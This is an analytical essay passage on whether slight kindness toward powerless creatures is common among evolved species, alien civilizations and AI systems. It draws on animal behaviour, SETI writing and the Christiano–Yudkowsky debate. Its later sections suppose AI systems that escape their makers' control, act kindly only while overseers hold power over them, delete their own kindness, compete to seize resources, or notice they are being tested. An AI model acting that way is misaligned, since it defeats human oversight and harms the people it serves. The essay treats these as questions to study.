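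### Octopuses

The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large brains independently, and many of their nerve cells are in their arms. They can learn to open jars and find their way through mazes, and one species carries coconut shells around to hide in.

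Most octopuses have little social life. They usually hunt and shelter alone, and many will eat a smaller octopus if they catch one. There are exceptions. At a crowded site off the coast of Australia, octopuses throw silt and shells at each other, and some octopuses hunt alongside fish and occasionally punch them. But an octopus doesn't grow up in a family or learn from its elders, and most species live for only a year or two.

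Octopuses show that flexible problem-solving can evolve without the group life that most theories of kindness rely on. This counts against any argument that a clever animal must have become clever by getting along with others and must therefore have some fellow feeling. It isn't evidence that octopuses are unkind, because hardly anyone has tested them for helpfulness, and an animal that seldom meets a companion in trouble has few chances to show it. One deep-sea octopus guarded her eggs for 53 months, apparently without eating, but her own offspring are the one group that Hamilton's rule predicts she would help.

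In 2018 Eric Edsinger and Gül Dölen gave a few octopuses MDMA (ecstasy) and found that they spent more time near a caged octopus. The drug acts on a protein that octopuses and humans both inherited from their common ancestor. If the result holds up in larger samples, it suggests that some of the chemistry of sociability evolved before social life did in either lineage. In that case, if octopuses ever evolved friendliness, it might be less independent of ours than half a billion years of separate evolution would suggest.

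Octopuses are also far from building a civilization. They don't pass on what they learn, so each one starts over. Solitary animals may be able to become clever but never technological. If so, minds like an octopus's would be found among intelligent species but not among civilizations.

### A sacred duty

Living in groups doesn't guarantee kindness either. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once it became about as intelligent as humans, but he did not think it would be the same as ours. If people grew up in exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

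He was describing real behaviour with a moral sense added. In autumn, when food becomes scarce, worker bees drive the males out of the hive to die. The males have no sting and can do nothing for the colony over the winter, so an intelligent bee with a moral sense might feel guilty for letting one back in to keep warm.

Darwin's bees would have what he called "some feeling of right or wrong", so conscience might be a convergent trait even if its contents are not. Nearly every social species that learns to talk could have moral rules, but knowing that a species has them would reveal very little about what they permit. People who hear that aliens are moral beings may picture something like human decency, when the aliens might most admire those who are strictest about killing their brothers.

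Such a species could still be kind by Christiano's low standard. A bee that kills her brothers every autumn could still give a millionth of her honey to lost beetles. She might even care somewhat about her brothers but think her duty mattered more. The bees are imaginary, so they can't count as an independent case, but the example is useful because it separates two things that humans tend to find together: strong feelings about right and wrong, and concern for those who have no power.

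### No second civilization

Neanderthals were probably the nearest thing to another humanity. One man from Shanidar Cave in Iraq lived for years with a badly damaged arm and probably poor sight, and many archaeologists think others must have looked after him. But Neanderthals separated from our ancestors well under a million years ago and later interbred with them, so their correlation with humans would be close to 1. They also built no cities before they died out.

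No other species has done so either. Leafcutter ants farm fungus in nests with millions of inhabitants, but no ant has invented a better way to farm and taught it to the rest. The animals in these experiments have also never had the kind of power that makes Christiano's question urgent. A rat that frees its cagemate can't decide what happens to every other species on a continent, or think about its own sympathy and decide whether to keep it.

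Better experiments would not fill this gap. Even if biologists could establish that 30 percent of independent animal lineages were slightly kind, the share among civilizations could be about 81 percent if kind lineages were ten times as likely as unkind ones to produce a civilization, or about 4 percent if they were a tenth as likely. Biologists could get the 30 percent from studying animals, but not this relative likelihood, because only our own lineage has built a civilization.

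## From humans to other civilizations and AI systems

Suppose biologists somehow established that a tenth of intelligent lineages are slightly kind. An astronomer deciding whether to answer a radio signal would need a different figure. Any civilization she can hear has survived long enough to transmit, and some civilizations may have spread much further than others. An engineer predicting how an AI will treat people would need yet another figure, because AI systems don't descend from animals.

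Writers sometimes fill these gaps with guesswork. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, observe that many discussions of contact with extraterrestrials assume one scenario, which comes from the writer's hopes and fears. Hopeful writers expect aggressive civilizations to destroy themselves, while gloomier ones expect the greediest civilizations to end up with most of the universe.

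### Do warlike civilizations destroy themselves?

In 1983, the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman made the hopeful argument that societies devoted to territory and aggression don't last long after they develop "apocalyptic weapons" (quoted in Friederich and Wenmackers, 2023, *The future of intelligence in the Universe*). They wrote that civilizations that avoid destroying themselves are "pre-adapted to live with other groups in mutual respect". Colonizing much of the Galaxy would take a very long time, so only the civilizations least inclined to conquer anybody would last long enough to do it.

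Even if very few civilizations survive, the survivors could make up nearly the whole population. According to daviddarling.info's *hazards to extraterrestrial civilizations*, Sagan and Iosif Shklovskii had earlier described two extremes. A civilization might destroy itself within 100 years of learning to communicate between the stars, or it might learn to live with itself and last for much more than 100 million years. Suppose 99 percent of civilizations last 100 years and 1 percent last 100 million. If new ones appear at a steady rate, about 99.99 percent of those in existence at any moment will be long-lived.

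Sagan and Newman's argument is better at explaining why survivors would be careful than why they would be kind. A state that leaves a nuclear-armed neighbour alone for fear of retaliation resembles the trader who keeps his promises for the sake of business. That fear gives it no reason to spare fish, which can't retaliate. A species could also avoid nuclear war because one ruthless state conquered all the others before the weapons spread. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) wrote that some civilizations set limits on what may be done and survive, while others, "not so lucky or so prudent", perish. The survivors could therefore be prudent without caring about the powerless, or merely lucky.

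Kindness and survival may still be indirectly connected. Revulsion at mass killing may make people both slower to launch their weapons and gentler towards animals. If so, kind lineages would be overrepresented among survivors, but nobody knows by how much. Humans have had nuclear weapons only since 1945, and fear of retaliation probably restrained their governments more than sympathy did. Anyone alive to examine that record would also find that humans had survived, however likely extinction had been.

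### Values that spread

How far a civilization expands, as well as how long it survives, affects how much it matters. Of two civilizations that last a billion years, one may stay at home while the other takes over a thousand galaxies. In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Buhler (2023) argues that some values encourage expansion more than others, so the civilizations with the most territory will tend to have those values. An agent that values spreading for its own sake will probably colonize faster than one that objects to polluting space.

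Buhler separates competition between civilizations from competition within them. The economist Robin Hanson described the second kind in 1998. He argued that, far from the origin of an expanding wave of colonists, the people at the front should come to value mainly whatever keeps them at the front, because those with other priorities fall behind. Buhler thinks competition within civilizations matters much more than competition between them, unless a civilization permanently fixes its values before competition has had time to change them.

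He considers the thesis trivially true but is unsure how strong the effect is. His best reason for doubting its strength is that more resources make almost any goal easier to achieve, so a civilization with gentle values could colonize as fast as possible and act on those values later. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that agents who want to create as many happy lives as possible would expand nearly as eagerly as "Locusts", his name for agents who want only to spread.

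Kindness is harder to postpone than Shulman's goal. A civilization that wants to create happy people can wait a billion years to do so, but one that cares about the creatures already living on a planet can't dismantle the planet first and help them afterwards. A kind civilization would have to make some allowance for weak creatures during the race, and how much this would slow it depends on how kind it is.

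Setting aside a millionth of its resources for kindness would barely slow a civilization's growth. Suppose two civilizations grow by repeated doubling, and the kind one grows a millionth more slowly for this reason. The unkind one would need a million doublings to become twice as large as the kind one. It would run out of matter long before that, since about 266 doublings are enough to turn a single atom into as many atoms as the observable universe contains. At that point, the kind civilization would be about 0.02 percent smaller than the other.

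A race for territory could magnify such a small handicap. If two fleets travel a million light years at nearly the speed of light, and one is a millionth slower, it arrives about a year late. That year could matter a great deal if the first to arrive takes everything. But the kind fleet could keep up by refueling at lifeless planets and leaving the inhabited ones alone, unless it needed every planet it passed. One reader of Buhler's essay suggested that with a good enough engine, even slightly expansionist civilizations would spread at close to the speed of light, about as fast as fanatical ones. Another thought that competition between civilizations had an extremely weak effect on values, and that competition within them had a fairly weak one.

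Selection for expansion therefore threatens benevolent civilizations more than it threatens slightly kind ones. A species that spent half its wealth on weaker creatures could easily lose to one that spent nothing. Slight kindness would be at risk mainly if it came with other scruples that slowed a civilization down, such as a reluctance to settle any planet without first studying it for years, or if some essential technology required harming the weak.

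Friederich and Wenmackers also doubt that the most successful expanders would be ruthless. A civilization that keeps spreading will eventually meet others doing the same, and it can try to eliminate them or find a way to coexist. They conjecture that the most successful strategies aim at coexistence in at least some circumstances, because both sides can gain from it. They add that such civilizations might let new ones arise in their territory, since a civilization that developed separately could have new solutions to common problems. That would be good news for humans, but this reason for sparing them depends on what the older civilization could gain, so it doesn't extend to creatures with nothing to teach.

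### Counting survivors or counting territory

Nobody has measured either effect, but a hypothetical example shows how much the results can differ. Suppose 10 percent of intelligent lineages are kind. If kind lineages survive five times as often as the others, they will make up about 36 percent of the survivors. Their share of civilizations would be the same if they were instead five times as likely to build one.

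Now suppose that kind and unkind lineages survive equally often, but each unkind civilization takes ten times as much territory as a kind one. For every kind civilization with one unit of territory, nine unkind ones will hold a total of 90 units, so kind civilizations will control 1/91 of the territory, or about 1 percent. The next table gives kind civilizations' share of all resources when both effects are combined.

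| How often kind civilizations survive, relative to unkind ones | Unkind ones take the same amount each | Unkind ones take 10 times as much | Unkind ones take 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 10% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 times as often | 36% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 50 times as often | 85% | 36% | 5% |

A survival advantage and a resource disadvantage of the same size cancel out. If kind civilizations survived ten times as often but each took a tenth as much territory, their share would return to 10 percent.

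Which type of civilization we might hear from by radio depends mostly on how many there are of each type and how many of them transmit, while which type eventually arrives in the Solar System depends more on how much territory each holds. We can't infer much about either from the original 10 percent without some idea of how survival and expansion depend on kindness. That 10 percent was also an assumption, and the causes of kindness might make it much too high or too low for species that can build a radio.

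### What it takes to build a radio

In *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology*, the anthropologist Jerome Barkow argues that any species humans can communicate with must be social and cooperative and have some form of culture, because solitary creatures, however intelligent, are very unlikely to accumulate the knowledge that technology requires. He also wonders why a member of a solitary species would want to talk to anyone on another planet.

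The historian of ideas David Dunér makes a related argument in *Interstellar Intersubjectivity*, part of Vakoch's collection *Extraterrestrial Altruism*. He argues that intelligence, social life, communication and technology all need intersubjectivity, or shared cognition, to emerge on a habitable planet. If he is right, every civilization we might contact can share thoughts in some way and very likely has some understanding of other minds. But such understanding does not imply kindness, since swindlers have it too.

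Barkow thinks that whether a cooperative species would be friendly depends partly on whom its ancestors fought. Human ancestors probably killed members of rival bands, and groups that cooperated better defeated the others. A species with that history would tend to favour its own group, so he recommends that messages to it emphasize friendliness. But another species might have become intelligent while competing with a second intelligent species, each killing the less capable members of the other. Its members might be automatically hostile to all other intelligent creatures, "consider peace with aliens insanity", and use their version of SETI to search for enemies.

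Human history contains a weak version of this second case. Modern humans long shared the Earth with Neanderthals and other hominids, who all disappeared. But humans also interbred with Neanderthals, and many people today would be delighted to meet an alien. So competition with another intelligent species doesn't always leave permanent hatred, though this contest may have been too short or too mild to test Barkow's idea properly.

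Barkow also imagines aliens whose young hatch alone, as frogs and insects do, and begin learning from others only at a later stage of development. Nobody in such a species would know whose children were whose, so Barkow argues that it could not have a hereditary nobility. The species could still be social and have technology such as radio telescopes, without ever having cared for a helpless infant. If kindness mostly grows out of parental care, these aliens could have very little of it.

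He concludes that humans should be very careful about sending messages. He thinks non-representational art would probably be safest if they must send something. He would also not reveal what humans look like, so that they could pretend to belong to the listeners' species if necessary. Vakoch disagreed in the same debate. He argued that any advanced civilization nearby would already have detected human radio signals, so a deliberate message could do no further harm and might do a great deal of good. His claim about harm would hold even if aliens were never kind, but whether a message does good depends partly on what the listeners want.

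### Inferring distant values from human ones

The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld made the most systematic attempt to learn about alien values from human ones in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). He argues that agents in distant parts of a very large universe can benefit from respecting each other's values, even though they will never communicate. If they reason in similar ways, one agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that the others will cooperate too. To cooperate, an agent has to know something about what the others want.

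He sees two main ways to find out. One is to study human values and treat them as a sample. The other is to study the processes that produce values, such as biological and cultural evolution, and work out what they would produce elsewhere. The second could in principle give a good map of values throughout the universe, but he thinks accurate predictions would be very difficult. He therefore suggests combining the two by taking a human value and asking whether evolution systematically favours it or humans just happened to acquire it.

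Too few people already accept Oesterheld's theory for a survey, so he looks at philosophers and at online communities where similar ideas are popular. He calls the result very weak evidence, because these people's values may depend on accidents of local history and may differ even from those of like-minded aliens in civilizations very similar to ours. He also warns against inventing stories about why human values must be universal, and recommends thinking up values that don't exist on Earth.

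One of his examples comes from the psychologist Paul Bain and colleagues, who asked people to imagine society in 2050 after some change, such as the legalization of marijuana. People expected such changes to affect crime, wealth and competence, but only the expectation that a change would make people more caring and moral reliably led them to support it. Oesterheld treats this as tentative evidence of what humans want for distant societies in general. Even if it is correct, it mostly shows that people want strangers to be nice, and a species could want that very much without doing anything to help animals such as fish on its own planet.

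Oesterheld is reasonably confident that many aliens care about satisfying the preferences of some other agents. But his example is "innocent" agents that can reciprocate, and the arguments he cites are largely about reciprocity. A creature that can return a favour has some power to reward, so this confidence doesn't carry over to kindness as defined here.

He also points out that a value can be widespread without helping outsiders. Loyalty might exist in nearly every civilization, but each species would be loyal to its own leaders. Concern for the weak could be similarly limited. If most aliens believed in protecting the weak of their own species, they would look kind in a survey of moral codes, but they still might not help a human refugee. Kindness as defined extends to whatever weak agents exist, so this shared morality wouldn't qualify.

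Inference is also difficult because the original species may no longer be in charge. Oesterheld expects many long-lasting civilizations to build artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than its makers), whose values could differ from theirs. The Conversation's *Seti why extraterrestrial intelligence is more likely to be artificial than biological* makes a similar point about whoever might send a message, and adds that humans have no idea what a superintelligent sender would intend. Will Aldred, commenting on Buhler's essay, suggested that AI could undo some effects of earlier selection, because the values of an AI that escaped its makers' control might be much closer to a random draw from all possible values.

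Suppose 36 percent of surviving civilizations began with a kind species, as in the earlier example, but AI systems have since replaced half of the founding species. If only 1 percent of those AI systems are kind, then kind species or kind AI systems now control about 18 percent of civilizations. If AI systems are kind as often as the species they replaced, the figure stays at 36 percent. An estimate for old civilizations therefore depends heavily on how often AI systems are kind.

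### Evolution and training

Christiano thought that training could produce slight kindness about as easily as evolution did. Nobody was trying to make humans kind as they evolved, whereas companies reward AI systems for doing things people like and train them to imitate humans, who are somewhat kind. Some people explain human kindness as instincts for looking after relatives or babies misfiring, and Christiano thought a similar explanation was about as plausible for AI training. He believed that humans, if anything, had stronger incentives to be unkind than AI systems do. He imagined AI systems having the same argument in reverse and laughing at the idea that evolved creatures could be kind.

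He thought it absurd to put the chance that AI systems would be kind close to zero. But he accepted that arguments about how training can go wrong might bring it down to about 50 percent or somewhat lower.

The pressures he described don't reward kindness as such. During training, the people an AI deals with have power over it, because their ratings determine how its program changes. An AI that treats them well is like the trader with a reputation to protect, and its behaviour would look the same whether or not it cared about them. But evolution rewarded looking after children and allies, not kindness as such, and concern for beetles may have been a side effect. Training could have similar side effects, though nobody can detect them just by watching an AI please the people who rate it.

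Yudkowsky expects side effects of a different kind. Evolution shaped people to want calorie-rich food and sex, which used to lead to survival and children. People later invented ice cream that makes them ill and condoms that let them have sex without children. In the same way, an AI trained to be helpful might come to want something that accompanied helpfulness during training, and abandon people once it could get that thing more directly. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky was applying this reasoning inconsistently. Yudkowsky had explained why humans stayed nice in new circumstances by pointing to pressures similar to those in AI training but, in Christiano's view, much weaker.

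Christiano was more impressed by Yudkowsky's point that evolution shaped humans mostly before they became clever, because AI developers keep training a system as it becomes more capable. A system clever enough to know when acting kindly benefits it can do so without any kind feelings, and further training could then remove those feelings wherever they get in the way. After reading Christiano, one participant in the discussion thought evolved aliens were somewhat more likely to be kind than the 5 percent he had assumed. He still expected AI systems not to be kind, partly because their training continues as they become more capable.

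Christiano replied that continued training would remove kindness only if it were a disadvantage during that training. He agreed that an AI would stop being kind if its developers trained it for long enough on cases where kindness was a serious liability. It isn't obvious how common such cases are. A system that learns to prove theorems or fix software rarely has to choose between its task and a weak creature's wishes, so most of its training may not remove slight kindness. Other tasks reward harm, as when a system earns a higher score by misleading a customer. Where kindness makes no difference to the task, the result depends on which motives a system tends to learn when several would work equally well, and nobody knows this for human brains or AI systems.

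Competition could continue after training. Another commentator expected AI systems to compete for resources and build successors, with the systems best at seizing resources producing the most copies. He thought tiny amounts of caring were especially likely to disappear, unless the systems learned to coordinate or one of them got far enough ahead to ignore the rest. The earlier calculation about doubling suggests that growth alone would be very slow to remove kindness that uses a millionth of a system's resources. But AI systems can also edit themselves, and one that regarded its kindness as waste could delete it quickly. Whether it would want to depends on whether it approves of being kind, and it might not, even if kindness uses few resources.

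### A narrow target

An AI could keep a little kindness and still be terrible for people. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that picks up millions or billions of preferences from its surroundings, including one for "free people getting what they want". The AI devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to that preference. They don't expect this to happen, but they argue that even if it did, people would probably not get a good future.

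One reason is that the preference can mean many things. The AI might grant every wish that fits within a small budget, until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. It might separate people so that they can't kill each other, but let most of them ruin their own minds with careless wishes. It might satisfy people's spite as faithfully as their love. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that nearly all living things count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, and think an actual outcome would be stranger.

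The other reason is that preferences interfere with each other. People who love nature might still, given the power, remove the parasites that eat other animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans could likewise want to change them first. Its small preference for human well-being would not then lead it to set aside a few resources and use them exactly as people would wish. In another of their examples, an AI has every human value except a liking for novelty, so it repeats the same best day forever.

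This argument is strongest against anyone who hears "slightly kind" and pictures a small version of a good person. It is less clear how narrow the target is. Suppose an AI has to make seven choices correctly, such as whose wishes count and whether people may change their minds, and has an even chance of getting each one right. If the choices are independent, it will get all seven right less than 1 percent of the time. But they may not be independent. An AI that asked people what they thought of its plans, and stopped when they objected, would correct several of these mistakes with one habit. If that habit settled six of the seven choices, the AI would need only the habit and the remaining choice, and with an even chance of each, it would succeed 25 percent of the time.

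Christiano relied on something like that habit when he argued that ordinary people would try something else if they saw that their help was unwelcome. Another participant in the thread added that not wanting to die is such a simple and deep human preference that almost any attempt to work out what people want should reveal it. Neither reply deals with every example. Asking people what they want doesn't settle whether an AI should ask nematodes as well, and people can agree to a series of small changes that leads to an awful outcome.

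If Anyone Builds It accepts that an AI might not need a complete list of human values. Yudkowsky and Soares think people could in principle build an AI that aims at whatever humans are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser. They consider this far beyond present methods, because developers train AI systems without understanding much of what goes on inside them. They also consider it a cosmic tragedy for humanity to receive only a millionth of the universe, however pleasant that millionth might be.

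In the 2023 thread, Soares tentatively conceded that there was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI keeping people alive and reshaping them. He wrote that he wasn't sure where his view would end up, and that he hadn't worked out whether he was more than 90 percent confident that an AI would simply leave people dead. He also considered adding footnotes to his warnings that everyone would die, to mention that an AI might store people's minds and run them later, though he didn't find that possibility very comforting.

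The concession concerns survival more than welfare. Soares found it easier to believe that most minds people could build might satisfy weak agents' preferences in some sense. He remained much more sceptical that those minds would care, even slightly, about what weak agents would want on careful reflection. Christiano thought this distinction mattered less, because an AI could avoid doing anything people considered as bad as death without first settling the philosophical question of what they really want. He accepted that humans might survive only as stored minds if an AI's kindness were one part in a trillion, but he didn't think they would have to die at all if it were one part in a billion.

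### Why a kind chatbot isn't a second case

People who use chatbots may feel that this dispute is settled. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually respond to distress with sympathy and will explain how to get a spider out of a bath unharmed. If a mind so different from ours is kind, it might seem to be the second example we need to address the n=1 problem.

A language model learns by predicting an enormous amount of human writing, including letters of condolence, children's stories about lost animals and arguments against cruelty, as well as a good deal of spite. A model that predicts this text well can produce kind sentences because humans wrote them first. Its developers then usually train it further to be helpful and to avoid causing harm. Treating the model as a separate case from humans would therefore count the same evidence twice.

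Suppose that on one theory, nearly all evolved species are kind, and on another, humans are the only kind species in the Galaxy. A model trained on human text would learn to write kindly on either theory, so its kind sentences have a Bayes factor of 1 between the two theories and should not change anyone's estimate of how common kindness is among aliens.

The same sentences can still be evidence about AI systems. They come from models trained on human text, so they help show how such models behave, and ten years ago nobody could be sure that training would make them so polite. The sentences can't establish whether a model has any concern for people that would remain if people lost their power over it. They are also weak evidence about systems that learned mainly by other methods, such as trial and error at difficult tasks.

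A more independent case would be an AI that had never learned from human writing. If several such systems developed in simulated worlds, competed for resources and spared weak creatures that could do nothing for them, that would be evidence that kindness can arise by more than one route. The evidence would be weaker if the designers had built those worlds with human social life in mind.

### Generosity games for language models

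Researchers can have language models play the same games they use to measure human generosity, but the models' choices are hard to interpret. In the dictator game, a model might give away half its points out of concern for the other player, or only because its training rewarded choices that look considerate.

Another kind of game tests cooperation. Four players each have 100 points, which they can keep or put into a common pool. The game doubles the pool and divides it equally among them. A contribution of 100 points gives the group 200 but returns only 50 to the contributor, so a selfish player keeps the points.

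Suppose a model that answered at once shared its points, while one that reasoned at length kept them. Habryka's suspicion that kindness breaks down under reflection could explain this, but training would be a simpler explanation. Economics textbooks discuss games like this one in detail and usually explain that a self-interested player should keep the points. A model trained to find correct answers may treat the game as an exam question and give the textbook solution. The model that shares may also be repeating human writing, plenty of which praises people who share.

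Neither game measures kindness well. The points are worth nothing to the model, so giving them away requires no sacrifice. The other players in the common-pool game aren't weak, since each has the same choice. The recipient in the dictator game is powerless within the game, but the developers who trained the model to be considerate have power over it. A model may also recognize that it is taking a test. A human player can also consider who has power over her and whether she is being tested, but researchers can at least pay her real money and check how she treats animals at home.

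A better experiment would give a model a goal that its training has led it to pursue, such as finishing a difficult task, and make a weak creature's wishes conflict slightly with that goal. The creature should be unable to reward the model, and nothing in the task should suggest that anyone cares how the model treats the creature. If the model often accepted a small setback to let the creature have what it wanted, even after long reasoning, the simplest selfish explanations would fail. But its developers might still have trained it to do this, and it would still have learned about weak creatures from people.
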